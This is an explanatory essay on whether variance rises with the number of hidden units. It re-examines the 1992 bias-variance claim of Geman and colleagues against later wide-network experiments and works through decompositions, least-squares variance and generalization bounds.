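# Does variance rise with the number of hidden units? The 1992 bias-variance claim about neural networks and the evidence from wide networks

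## Bias, variance and the width of a network

The bias-variance tradeoff is the claim that a more flexible model makes smaller systematic errors (bias), but its predictions depend more on the particular examples it was trained on (variance). Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this claim to neural networks. They wrote that a network's bias falls and its variance rises as it gets more hidden units, and this became standard teaching. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured both quantities in far wider networks and found that both can fall as width increases. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance rises and then falls.

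### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network to which the claim applies has a single layer of hidden units between input and output. The input is a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. Every hidden unit multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with one extra weight (the unit's threshold), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Geman and colleagues used the sigmoid, which is S-shaped. The output unit then does the same with the values of the hidden units. With s for the curve, x for the input and j for the number of a hidden unit:

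hⱼ = s(bⱼ + wⱼ · x)

f(x) = s(c + Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ)

The width of the network is the number of hidden units, H. The weights are c, each aⱼ and bⱼ, and the numbers in each list wⱼ.

Training means finding good values for the weights. It starts from small random values and computes the error E, which is the average squared difference between the network's output and the target over the training examples. Gradient descent then changes all the weights W a little, in the direction that lowers E fastest, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

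W(t+1) = W(t) − ε∇E(W(t))

Here ε is the step size and ∇E is the gradient, the list of slopes of E with respect to each weight. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute those slopes. Two runs on the same data can end at different weights because they start from different random weights.

A network with one hidden unit can produce only a single smooth step across the space of inputs. A wider network adds several steps together, and with enough units it can match every training target. It can also reproduce any narrower network, since the extra units have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero. The best function the network can represent therefore never gets worse as H grows, but gradient descent may not find that function from a limited sample.

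A network of this kind with d inputs, H hidden units and K outputs has (d+1)H + (H+1)K weights. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) used 784-pixel images of digits and ten outputs, one per digit, so each hidden unit added 795 weights. They expected an exact fit to need roughly as many weights as the number of training examples times the number of outputs. With 4,000 examples, that is 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, and the training error did reach about zero near that width.

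That point is the interpolation threshold, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise places where training error first reaches zero. A network with more weights than an exact fit requires is overparameterized. This depends on the data as well as the network's size, so even a very large network may not be overparameterized. By the same count, exactly fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in about a thousand classes, would require around a billion weights, and Belkin and colleagues noted that many networks used on it had fewer.

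### The decomposition of squared error

The target y for a given input x may be uncertain. For example, a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7. The average target at x, written g, is the best possible prediction under squared error. The average of (y − g)² at x is the noise, the part of the error that no predictor can remove.

Now let f be the prediction that a network makes at x after training on one random training set, and let m be the average of f over all the training sets of that size that might have turned up. Then

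bias = (m − g)²

variance = the average of (f − m)² over training sets

and both quantities are then averages over inputs as well. Many authors keep the word "bias" for the plain difference m − g and write "squared bias" for its square. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, say simply "bias" for the whole term, on the ground that the square is there only because the error is a squared one.

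The proof that these pieces add up to the total takes a few lines. Split the distance from the prediction to the best answer at the average prediction:

f − g = (f − m) + (m − g)

(f − g)² = (f − m)² + (m − g)² + 2(f − m)(m − g)

We average both sides over training sets. In the last term, the cross term, m − g is the same for every training set, so it comes outside the average. The remaining factor, the average of f − m, is zero because m is defined as the average of f. The cross term therefore vanishes, and the average of (f − g)² is variance plus bias.

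The same trick brings in the noise. Write y − f as (y − g) + (g − f), where y is the target of a new test example. The new target has nothing to do with the training set, and y − g averages to zero at x, so this cross term vanishes too:

expected test error = noise + bias + variance

Suppose there are only three possible training sets, all equally likely, and they give the predictions 2, 4 and 6 at an input where the best answer is 5. The average prediction is 4, so the bias is (4 − 5)² = 1. The predictions differ from their average by 2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3. The squared errors against the best answer are 9, 1 and 1. Their mean is 11/3, which is the sum of the bias and the variance. The cross terms for the three training sets are 4, 0 and −4, so they cancel in the average.

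Noise in the training targets is called label noise. It changes f differently from one training set to the next, so it adds to the variance, whereas noise in the test targets adds the same constant to the error of every model. Experimenters sometimes deliberately give a share of the training examples wrong labels to make the effects of label noise easier to see.

### Why a sum is not a tradeoff

The decomposition is an identity that holds for any model with squared error, whatever its size, so it doesn't determine how bias and variance change with size. If a wider network gives 1, 5 and 9 on the three training sets of the example, its bias is 0 and its variance is 32/3, so bias has fallen and variance has risen, as the tradeoff predicts. But the wider network could equally give 4, 5 and 6, in which case its bias is 0 and its variance is 2/3, and both have fallen.

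Nothing holds the total error constant, so bias or variance can shrink without the other growing. Textbooks often print the decomposition formula next to the claim of a tradeoff, which makes the formula look like evidence for the claim. For this reason, Neal (2019) argues in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a master's thesis that includes the 2018 experiments, that textbooks should state that the "decomposition does not imply a tradeoff".

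Part of the trouble is that "the tradeoff" can mean any of three claims:

- **Rising variance:** the variance of a neural network goes up as its width goes up.
- **The U-shape:** test error first falls and then rises as width grows.
- **The price:** lower bias always costs higher variance, in any model.

Geman and colleagues claimed both that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance" and that variance rises with the number of hidden units. A course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, shows how easily one claim about bias and variance can be taken to imply another. It teaches that a more flexible model has less bias and more variance, and that its error on new data, which is the sum of the two, must therefore fall and then rise.

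Falling bias and rising variance produce a U-shaped total error only if variance, at some point, grows faster than bias shrinks. Suppose that at three increasing widths the bias is 10, 5 and 3 and the variance is 1, 1.5 and 1.8. Variance rises throughout, but the sum falls from 11 to 6.5 to 4.8.

Test error can fall while variance rises in real methods, not only in made-up examples. Neal's example is boosting, which builds a predictor by adding up many weak ones, round after round. Its test error often keeps falling as the rounds go on, but Bühlmann and Yu showed in 2003 that its variance keeps growing, by ever smaller amounts. A falling test error in wide networks is therefore not enough to refute rising variance, and testing that claim required measuring the variance itself.

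If test error rises over some range of widths while bias falls, variance must be rising over that range, but we can't infer from this how variance behaves in networks ten times as wide. Belkin and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to a curve on which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. An experiment that stopped at the peak would have found only a U-shaped curve.

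The claim that lowering bias always raises variance is universal, so one model whose bias and variance fall together is enough to refute it. The tradeoff would still hold in many particular cases. For example, the k-nearest-neighbour method predicts the average target of the k training examples closest to x, and a smaller k lowers bias and raises variance. But this is not much evidence about the effect of adding hidden units.

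Neal used falling bias as a check that wider networks had more capacity, but Brown and Ali show that bias can fall without a model becoming more capable. Bias depends on the average of many trained models, which may be something no single model could produce. For example, a regression stump is a predictor with one jump between two constant values. The average of two stumps that jump in different places has two jumps, and may fit better than any stump can. In one of Brown and Ali's experiments with decision trees, bias reached zero while even the best possible tree still made errors. Neal's check is hardly needed for width, since a wider network contains the narrower ones by construction, but this does not guarantee that bias falls, so bias still has to be measured.

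### Measuring bias and variance

Nobody can average over every possible training set, so experimenters train many networks of the same width on different samples, run them on the same test inputs, and estimate m by averaging their predictions. They repeat this at each width. Geman and colleagues drew 100 independent training sets for each setting in their experiments with artificial data. They had generated the data themselves, so they also knew g exactly.

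With real data g is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the label of the test example. Yang and colleagues define bias as the squared distance between the average prediction and the label, which includes the noise in the bias. Because the noise is the same at every width, it does not affect how the curves change with width, but a bias that stays above zero may be partly noise.

Fresh training sets are scarce too. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, into two random halves and trained one network on each. In their main experiment they did this three times, which gave six networks at each width. Neal made 50 training sets by bootstrap, sampling from the original set with replacement, and trained 50 networks at each width. Neither method quite matches the experiment in the definition. The two halves of a split share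 no examples, but each network gets only half the data. Bootstrap samples are as large as the original set, but they contain repeats and share many examples with one another.

The variance computed from a small sample of networks also needs a correction. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 had a variance of 8/3 assuming no other training sets were possible. If they are three draws from a much larger range of possibilities, their own average is typically closer to them than the long-run average is, so dividing by three gives too small a variance on average. Yang and colleagues divide by one less than the number of networks, which gives 8/2 = 4. They then subtract the variance from the total error to get the bias. In the example this gives 11/3 − 4 = −1/3, which is impossible because the bias term is a square. Three networks at a single input are too few for a reliable estimate, so experimenters average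 over thousands of test inputs and, when possible, over several random splits.

Most of these experiments are about classification, where people usually measure the error rate. The error rate does not decompose into bias and variance the way squared error does. Experimenters can still use squared error by making the target a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, then adding up the squared differences over the list.

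The result also depends on what changes between runs. If each run starts from new random weights, the measured variance includes both sampling variance, which comes from the choice of training examples, and optimization variance, which comes from the starting weights and other randomness in training.

The measured bias and variance also depend on which part of the training data varies. In a random design, each training set has newly drawn inputs and labels. In a fixed design, the inputs stay the same and only the labels vary. If the task has no label noise and the training procedure has no randomness, every run under a fixed design is identical, so the variance is zero and all the error counts as bias. Under a random design, the predictions change with the inputs, and that change counts as variance. Yang and colleagues point out that the fixed design therefore tends to give a larger bias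 and a smaller variance for the same networks.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, study how the choice of test inputs affects bias and variance. In the traditional fixed setting of statistics, the test inputs are the training inputs with new labels. For ordinary least-squares regression, they proved that testing on new inputs instead never lowers either bias or variance, and generally raises both. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, for whom a random design moves error from bias into variance, because the two papers change different things. Rosset and Tibshirani change only the test points and still compute the variance with the training inputs held constant, whereas Yang and colleagues change which fluctuations count as variance. That choice can alter the shape of the bias curve. Theorists working with a fixed design had found models whose bias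 rises to a peak, while Yang and colleagues, with a random design, measured a bias that only fell as width grew.

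## The 1992 claim and the experiments behind it

### How big a network should be

Geman and colleagues introduced the question of network size through a curve-fitting problem with one input. The learner sees 100 values of y = g(x) + noise at evenly spaced values of x, where g is unknown and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

One way to guess g is to draw a curve through every data point. At a data point, the prediction is then g(x) plus the noise in that one target. The noise averages to zero over training sets, so the bias at that point is zero, and

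variance = average of (g + noise − g)² = average of noise² = 0.2² = 0.04

The opposite approach is to pick a curve in advance and ignore the data. The variance is then zero, but the bias is probably large.

A neural network can come close to either extreme, depending on its size, so they asked, "How big a network should we employ?" With one hidden unit, the bias is likely to be large. Adding hidden units lowers it until the network passes through every data point. They wrote that there is then "the danger of a significant variance contribution" to the error, but added that incomplete convergence, where training stops before the weights have settled, may reduce this danger.

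This argument is more careful than the claim that became standard teaching, but it does not cover what networks do between the data points. At the data points, every network that fits the data exactly has the same variance, 0.04 in the example, whether it has 50 hidden units or 50,000. If variance keeps rising beyond the size needed for an exact fit, the increase must come from between the data points.

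Elsewhere in the paper they claimed more boldly that a machine that can approximate a broad range of functions "is necessarily sensitive to the idiosyncrasies of the particular data" it learns from. They were cautious again when they introduced their experiments, calling higher variance "the expected price" of more hidden units. Chauvin, and Morgan and Bourlard, had reported such a tradeoff in 1990. They found it too in their own experiments with artificial data, but warned that the results for handwritten digits were more complex.

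The expectation that variance rises with the number of hidden units came partly from an analogy. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" treated the number of hidden units as a smoothing parameter, like k in the k-nearest-neighbour method. Increasing k lowers variance because averaging over more targets cancels more of the noise, but it tends to raise bias because the added points are further away. Hidden units don't average targets, so the analogy needed an experimental test.

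The practical advice that follows from the argument is to let the data choose the size. Geman and colleagues described cross-validation, the most widely studied way to do this. For a given number of hidden units H, leave out one training example, train on the rest, and measure the squared error on the example left out. Do this for each of the N examples and average:

A(H) = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))²

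Here f₋ᵢ is the network trained without example i. The best H has the smallest A(H). Computing A(H) can require N training runs for each H, which was a lot of computation in 1992. A(H) estimates total error directly, so the method doesn't depend on whether variance rises or falls with width.

### Why they wanted to design the bias

The number of hidden units was a small part of an argument about whether machines can learn hard tasks, such as vision and speech recognition, from examples alone. A parametric method assumes the form of the answer, for example that a straight line separates two classes. It needs little data, but if the assumption is wrong, it converges on a wrong answer. A nonparametric method makes no such assumption. Geman and colleagues classed neural networks as nonparametric, along with nearest neighbours and decision trees.

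Nonparametric methods are attractive because they are consistent, meaning that their predictions approach the best possible ones as the training set grows without limit. A neural network of fixed size is not consistent, because there are some functions it can never approximate well. It becomes consistent if its number of hidden units increases with the size of the training set, but slowly enough.

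The outline of the proof shows why the number of hidden units has to grow slowly relative to the amount of training data. Let f* be the best function that a network with H hidden units can represent, and let f be the one with the lowest training error. By definition, the training error of f is no higher than that of f*. If training error is close to true error for both functions, then f is nearly as good as f*. The law of large numbers guarantees this closeness for f*, which does not depend on the training set, but not for f, which was chosen using the same data that are used to measure its error. The proof therefore requires training error to be close to true error simultaneously for every function the network can represent, which takes more data when there are more such functions.

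The 1992 paper calls the training sets required by such proofs prohibitively large, though it also says that this is a kind of worst-case analysis and that the bounds are not tight. The proof also applies to the network with the lowest possible training error, and gradient descent may produce a different one.

Their main example of a hard task was recognizing every legible handwritten character, in any style, size, position and lighting, on any material. A person can label all of these without error, so a consistent method would approach zero error with enough training data. But they wrote that a training set large enough to cover all the variation "exists only in theory". Some inputs will be unlike anything in the training set, and for these a general-purpose method can rely on little more than the assumption that the answer changes smoothly with the input.

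They acknowledged that general-purpose methods had useful applications. At General Motors, a decision-tree method had used 470 examples with 80 process variables to find settings for a casting process that cut scrap by over 75%. But the engineers needed only one good range of settings, so the tree didn't have to be accurate for other settings. Lenders who used neural networks to assess loan applications had data on many thousands of past loans, with only about 20 variables.

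For harder tasks, they proposed designing the bias by restricting the machine in advance to functions that suit the problem. A smaller set of functions reduces variance, and the restriction does no harm as long as the set still contains the right function or a good approximation to it. They concluded that the feedforward networks of the time were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception", that faster hardware would not help, and that finding the right built-in representations mattered more than the learning algorithm.

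This conclusion only requires flexible learners to have high variance on training sets of the size people can collect. That could be true even if variance didn't rise with every added hidden unit, for example if the widest networks had less variance than somewhat narrower ones. The conclusion is also about sample size, so it has little bearing on what a network could learn from millions of examples.

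### The sinusoid experiments

The first experiments use artificial data. Each input is a point in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, and the curve x₂ = sin(πx₁/2) runs across the rectangle in three full waves. In the deterministic task, the target is 0.9 for points above the curve and −0.9 for points below it. In the ambiguous task, the point first moves to a random place within a distance of 1, and the target depends on which side of the curve it lands. A point near the curve can therefore get either target, and the best prediction there is between the two.

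For each task, Geman and colleagues drew 100 training sets of 100 points, 50 from each class. They trained networks with 1 to 15 hidden units for 3,000 steps of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.05 and random starting weights between −0.2 and 0.2.

On the deterministic task, the networks with 15 hidden units had the lowest total error. This was the largest size tested, so the experiment gave no sign that a network could be too big for the task. On the ambiguous task, a single hidden unit was best. Such a network can only divide the rectangle along a straight line, so it cannot follow the waves. With 100 noisy points, using a network that could follow them increased variance more than it reduced bias.

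At five hidden units on the ambiguous task, the variance was about 0.13 and the bias about 0.05, so variance made up nearly three quarters of the total. A single network's output differed from the average output by roughly 0.36 (the square root of 0.13), on a scale from −0.9 to 0.9. The paper's pictures show two such networks, trained on different data, that differ a great deal. But the average of all 100 networks is close to the best prediction except at the two ends of the rectangle and at the peaks and troughs of the waves.

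The paper also mapped bias and variance across the rectangle for networks with 1 and 15 hidden units, again on the ambiguous task. The networks with 15 hidden units had less bias and more variance.

For comparison, they ran the k-nearest-neighbour method on both tasks, with k from 1 to 10. Bias rose and variance fell on both tasks as k grew. The best k was two or three for the deterministic task and eight or nine for the ambiguous one, which had more noise to average away. They described the pattern in the neural network results as analogous.

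### The digit experiments

The second set of experiments used 1,200 handwritten digits that Isabelle Guyon had collected at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Twelve people had written each digit ten times, and each picture was a grid of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The writers had followed a standard model for each digit, which made recognition rather easy. Geman and colleagues wanted a harder problem, so they flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They judged that most of the digits were still unambiguous.

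The 1992 experiments used 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200, with 20 examples of each digit, from another 600. Any two training sets therefore shared about a third of their examples. This overlap probably made the measured variance smaller than it would have been with fresh data for each training set, though it did so at every width.

The target was a list of ten numbers, 0.9 for the correct digit and −0.9 for the other nine, and the error was the sum of the ten squared differences between output and target. An error of 1 on this scale means about 20% of the digits are misclassified, and an error of 2 means about 40%. A predictor that always gives the average target, −0.72 for each digit, has an error of about 2.9.

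"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" first tests two older methods, with 100 training sets for each. For nearest neighbours, the distance between two pictures is the number of pixels that differ. The kernel method averages the targets of all the training examples, giving more weight to the closer ones, and the bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In both methods, averaging more broadly raised the bias and lowered the variance. Neal, who disputes the claim about neural networks, accepts these two results as clear tradeoffs.

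Later in the paper they used nearest neighbours to show that a designed bias can reduce error. On clean versions of the digits, they replaced the pixel count with a measure of how much one picture would have to be distorted to match another. Under this measure, a shifted digit is at distance zero from the original, and a stroke at a slightly different angle adds only a little distance. The error was significantly lower than with the pixel count. The best neural network result was almost identical to the best nearest-neighbour result with the pixel count.

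The neural networks were harder to assess because their results also depended on how long they trained. In networks with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose steadily during training. Total error was lowest after about 100 steps, although the fit to the training data kept improving afterward.

They attributed much of this variance to the many solutions that fit the data about equally well. They illustrated this with a polynomial whose degree is higher than the number of data points. Many such polynomials pass through all the points, and which one we get may depend on the algorithm and where it starts. A larger model has more solutions available, but its variance may not be higher, because the algorithm might still choose similar solutions each time.

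For the graph of error against width, they stopped training at each width after the number of steps that gave the lowest total error. They trained networks with up to 24 hidden units, generally 50 of each size but only 10 with 24 units. The lowest total error was about 2, so even the best networks got about 40% of the digits wrong.

They summed up the graph in a sentence that later authors often quote: "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". They called this the basic trend but admitted that the graph did not show it perfectly, because variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems, which complicate overfitting, and perhaps to stopping the training early.

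Part of the dip at 24 units may also come from the variance formula, which divides by the number of networks instead of by one less. This makes the estimate 2% too low with 50 networks and 10% too low with the 10 networks used at 24 units, so the variance there would look about 8% lower than at the other sizes. It can't explain a fall that begins at smaller widths, where there were 50 networks.

### Two readings of the same graphs

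Neal re-examined these graphs in 2019 and found that they only partly agree with the claim. On the digits, variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the graph. On the deterministic sinusoid, it falls between 7 and 15 hidden units. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* had mentioned the first decline but not the second. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* measured bias and variance again because of this "shaky" evidence.

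A year later, Yang and colleagues wrote that the 1992 paper gives "experimental evidence that the variance is indeed increasing" with width. They did not discuss the graphs. They had already included the sentence in an earlier version of their paper, from 2020, and kept it.

The ambiguous sinusoid task supports this second reading. Variance is higher with 15 hidden units than with one, and Neal's objections concern only the other two graphs.

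The results on the deterministic sinusoid partly support both sides. Geman and colleagues described the 15-unit networks as high-variance, presumably in comparison with the smallest ones, and variance was indeed higher at 15 units than at the smallest width. But it was higher still at 7 units, so variance fell as width increased over the second half of the range.

The digit graph fits the 1992 sentence worst. Variance declines over the last two thirds of the graph, from about 8 hidden units to 24. That is much more than a dip among the largest networks, and it is odd to call the earlier rise the basic trend. Total error also fell as hidden units were added, so the graph doesn't have the U-shape we would expect from the tradeoff.

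Neal's reading is therefore more accurate for two of the three graphs, and "indeed increasing" is too strong a summary of the whole paper. Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in variance in their own, much larger networks. They pointed out this shape in the graphs of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, but not in those from 1992.

Early stopping could in principle explain the decline, as the 1992 authors suggested. The starting weights are close to zero, so at first all the networks give nearly the same output and there is hardly any variance, but it builds up during training. If the best moment to stop came sooner in wider networks, they would have less variance because they had trained for less time. The paper gives the best stopping time only for four hidden units, so we can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

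But this explanation doesn't work for the deterministic sinusoid, where every network trained for the same 3,000 steps. Differences in convergence could still have played a part, since wide and narrow networks may not get equally close to their final weights in that time. In the later experiments of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, variance fell with width both with and without early stopping.

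The same doubt limits what Neal can conclude from the digit graph. The graph is good evidence that the 1992 claim doesn't describe the paper's own data, but weaker evidence that variance falls with width in general, because we don't know what those networks would have done if they had trained to the end.

### How large the networks were for their data

A natural defence of the 1992 paper is that its networks were too small to show a decline in variance. We can check how far this is true by comparing the number of weights with the number of target values. The paper doesn't give the number of weights, but we can calculate it from the networks' layout.

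Including the thresholds, a digit network with 256 inputs, h hidden units and ten outputs has

257h + 10(h + 1) = 267h + 10

weights. A training set of 200 digits has ten target values for each digit, so there are 2,000 values to fit. In the sinusoid experiments there are two inputs and one output, which gives 3h + h + 1 = 4h + 1 weights for 100 target values.

| Hidden units | Weights, digits (2,000 targets) | Weights, sinusoid (100 targets) |
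|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,078 | 17 |
| 7 | 1,879 | 29 |
| 8 | 2,146 | 33 |
| 15 | 4,015 | 61 |
| 24 | 6,418 | not tested |

By the rough rule of one weight per target value, the digit networks became overparameterized between 7 and 8 hidden units, and the largest had more than three times as many weights as the rule requires. The defence therefore fails for the digit networks, at least by this rule. It is stronger for the sinusoid networks, which stopped at 15 hidden units and would have needed about 25 to reach 100 weights.

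The crossing point for the digits is close to the width of about 8 at which, by Neal's description, variance begins to fall. The 1992 graph may therefore already contain a variance peak at the interpolation threshold, but the deterministic sinusoid is a reason for caution. Variance fell there between 7 and 15 hidden units, where the networks had only 29 to 61 weights for 100 targets. Those targets follow a simple rule, so a network might fit them with fewer than 100 weights, but the authors published no training errors for this task to confirm it.

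Early stopping is a more serious problem for the comparison, because the interpolation threshold depends on training time as well as the number of weights. The four-unit networks were still improving their fit to the training data when their total error was lowest. Stopping well before convergence consistently gave better results on the digits, so the networks with 8 or even 24 hidden units had probably not fitted all 2,000 targets either, although they had enough weights to do so. A network that stops early has moved only part of the way from its small starting weights, and is less flexible than its number of weights suggests. The size of this effect may vary with width, so we can't correct for it by moving the crossing point a fixed distance along the graph.

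## Why rising variance was a reasonable expectation for small networks

The 1992 graphs were weak evidence that variance rises with width, but researchers at the time had better reasons to expect it. The best was a theorem about least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model.

### The variance of least squares

A linear model multiplies each of N features of an input by a weight and adds up the products. The features can be the raw inputs or anything computed from them, such as powers of x, so polynomials count as linear models. Least squares finds the N weights that give the smallest squared error on the m training examples.

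Take a fixed design, so that only the labels vary. Let X be the table of features, with m rows and N columns. The list of targets is y = g + ε, where g holds the best possible predictions at the training inputs and ε holds the label noise, which is independent across examples and has variance σ². The least-squares weights θ and the predictions at the training inputs are

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Xθ = Py, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

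The noise averages to zero, so the average prediction is Pg, and the prediction from any single run differs from it by Pε. The variance, averaged over the m training inputs, is therefore the average of |Pε|² over runs, divided by m.

P is symmetric, and multiplying P by itself gives P again, so |Pε|² equals εᵀPε. Written out, this is the sum of Pᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ over all pairs of examples. The terms with two different examples average to zero because their noise is independent, and each εᵢ² averages to σ². That leaves σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is its trace. The trace of a product doesn't change when we move the last factor to the front, so

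trace(P) = trace(XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹) = N

because the product on the right is the identity matrix with N rows. Hence

variance = σ²N/m

Neal gives a version of this proof and calls the result classic. Intuitively, the noise in m labels can point in m independent directions. A model with N weights can reproduce N of them, so it copies a fraction N/m of the noise into its predictions.

With 100 examples, 10 parameters give a variance of 0.1σ² and 50 parameters give 0.5σ². If the features can also express g exactly, so that there is no bias, we can work out the errors too:

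| Parameters (100 examples) | Variance | Training error | Error on new labels at the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.9σ² | 1.1σ² |
| 50 | 0.5σ² | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² |
| 100 | σ² | 0 | 2σ² |

The training error falls to zero while the error on new labels rises, which is textbook overfitting. The last row gives the variance of a curve that passes through every data point, as in the 1992 curve-fitting problem.

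Each parameter adds σ²/m to the variance. An extra feature can't raise the bias at the training inputs, because Pg is the closest point to g that the features can produce, and adding features can't move it farther away. So an extra parameter reduces the expected error only if it lowers the bias by more than σ²/m. In this setting, a larger model does have more variance. Testing on new inputs doesn't reduce that variance, since Rosset and Tibshirani's result means that it is at least as high there, on average, as at the training inputs.

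### Smoothing methods

Geman and colleagues had compared hidden units with the settings of smoothing methods, and these settings really do move bias and variance in opposite directions. Many smoothing methods predict with a weighted sum of the training targets, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where the weights depend on the inputs but not on the labels. With the inputs fixed, the variance of the prediction is then

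σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²

The k-nearest-neighbour method averages k targets, so its variance is σ²/k. Least squares with m/k parameters, fitted to m examples, has the same variance. With 100 examples, averaging 10 neighbours gives the same variance as fitting 10 parameters, and averaging two gives the same variance as fitting 50.

In kernel regression, a larger bandwidth spreads the weight over more targets, which lowers the variance but blurs sharp features of the true function. A smoothing spline is a flexible curve with a limit or penalty on how much it bends. A tight limit gives a nearly fixed shape with little variance and a lot of bias, while a loose one lets the curve pass through every data point. Geman and colleagues wrote that this limit "plays a role similar to the number of weights" in a network. For polynomials, the degree controls this trade-off, and the least-squares formula applies directly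 because a polynomial of degree p in one input has p + 1 parameters.

By the time of Neal's thesis there was a good deal of evidence of this kind. Neal lists Wahba and Wold's 1975 work on cubic splines, Hastie and Tibshirani's 1990 work on running averages and Geurts's 2002 work on the size of decision trees. The statistician Ulf Grenander had called the idea an "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s. Someone who had seen this pattern in several methods could reasonably guess that it would also hold for hidden units.

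However, the number of neighbours can't go below one, where the method is most flexible and reproduces every training target. A network can grow well beyond the size needed to fit every target, and the nearest-neighbour results don't show what happens at those sizes.

Geman and colleagues also noted that a nearest-neighbour prediction depends only on the training set and k, whereas a network's output depends on the details of training as well.

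### Bounds that grow with the network

Learning theory seemed to offer more direct support, since some of its theorems were about neural networks. The simplest kind of theorem concerns a finite list of K classifiers. For any one of them, the probability that its error rate on m training examples differs from its true error rate by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the K is at most K times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a guarantee for all K classifiers at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

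true error ≤ training error + √((log K + log(2/δ)) / 2m)

A longer list makes the last term larger, because there are more chances for some classifier to look good by luck.

A network with adjustable weights can compute infinitely many functions, so K has to give way to another measure of size. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row, but they can't do this for any set of four. Their VC dimension is therefore 3. With V for the VC dimension, a standard bound is

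true error ≤ training error + √((8V log(2em/V) + 8 log(4/δ)) / m)

For many models V is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and for neural networks it grows with the number of weights. If V is 1,000, δ is 0.05 and there are a million examples, the last term is about 0.26, and doubling V raises it to 0.36. With V at 1,000 and only 10,000 examples, the term is about 1.8, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that can't exceed 1.

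In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how many training examples a network needs. If a network with W weights correctly classifies nearly all of a large enough training set, it will almost certainly classify a fraction 1 − ε of new examples correctly. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, "large enough" means W/ε examples, or about ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy.

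Andrew Barron's bound, first presented at a workshop in 1991, comes closest to the 1992 claim because it is about squared error and the number of hidden units. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, considered a network with one hidden layer of H sigmoid units and d inputs, fitted to m examples. Up to constant factors, its expected squared distance from the target function is at most

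C²/H + (Hd/m) log m

The first term limits the approximation error, the distance from the target function to the best network of that size. C measures how rapidly the target function varies by adding up its frequencies, each weighted by its strength. The second term limits the estimation error, the distance from that best network to the one fitted to the data. It grows almost exactly as σ²N/m does, in proportion to the number of weights per example. Barron called the two errors "bias" and "variance" when comparing them with older statistical theory, though they are not quite the same quantities.

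The sum is smallest when H is about C√(m/(d log m)). If C and the unknown constants are 1, and there are 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, the bound is lowest at about 10 hidden units, where it is 0.19. A network of that size has 121 weights, or one for every 83 examples. At 100 hidden units the bound is 0.93.

This result was encouraging for neural network researchers at the time. For the functions it covers, the best bound shrinks with the sample size at nearly the same rate regardless of the number of inputs, whereas methods that combine a fixed set of curves do much worse with many inputs. But anyone who used the bound to predict the error would have chosen a small network.

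### Why a growing bound is not a growing error

An upper bound on error can rise while the error itself falls. If the true errors of the networks with 10 and 100 hidden units were 0.10 and 0.05, both would satisfy the bounds of 0.19 and 0.93, and the larger network would be better. To conclude that larger networks have larger errors, we would need a lower bound that grows with the number of hidden units, and Neal points out that it would have to hold for the cases people meet in practice.

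Baum and Haussler proved a lower bound on the number of training examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy. With fewer than about W/ε examples, where W is the number of weights and ε is the allowed error rate, any learning algorithm for a fully connected network with one hidden layer will, for some distributions of examples, fail a fixed share of the time to reach that accuracy. This limits what anyone can guarantee about large networks. But those distributions may be nothing like photographs or speech, so the result doesn't rule out large networks doing well on such data.

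Textbook authors knew that the upper bounds were loose. Neal quotes a 2012 textbook by Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, who defend using the VC bound to rank models because it tends to be "equally loose for different learning models". The argument depends on this premise. If the gap between bound and error is about the same for every model, the model with the lowest bound also has the lowest error. They supported the premise from experience, since models with a lower VC dimension tended to do better in real applications. It was an open question whether this would also hold for networks with more weights than examples.

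In his proof, Barron clipped the network's output to the known range of the targets, so its squared error could never exceed a fixed number. Once Hd is greater than m/log m, the second term is so large that the theorem holds because of this limit alone. In the numerical example, this happens at about 109 hidden units. Beyond that width the bound keeps growing, but it gives no information about the network. Barron also limited the search for the best size to H ≤ m/d, in line with what he called the statistical rule that a model should have fewer parameters than examples.

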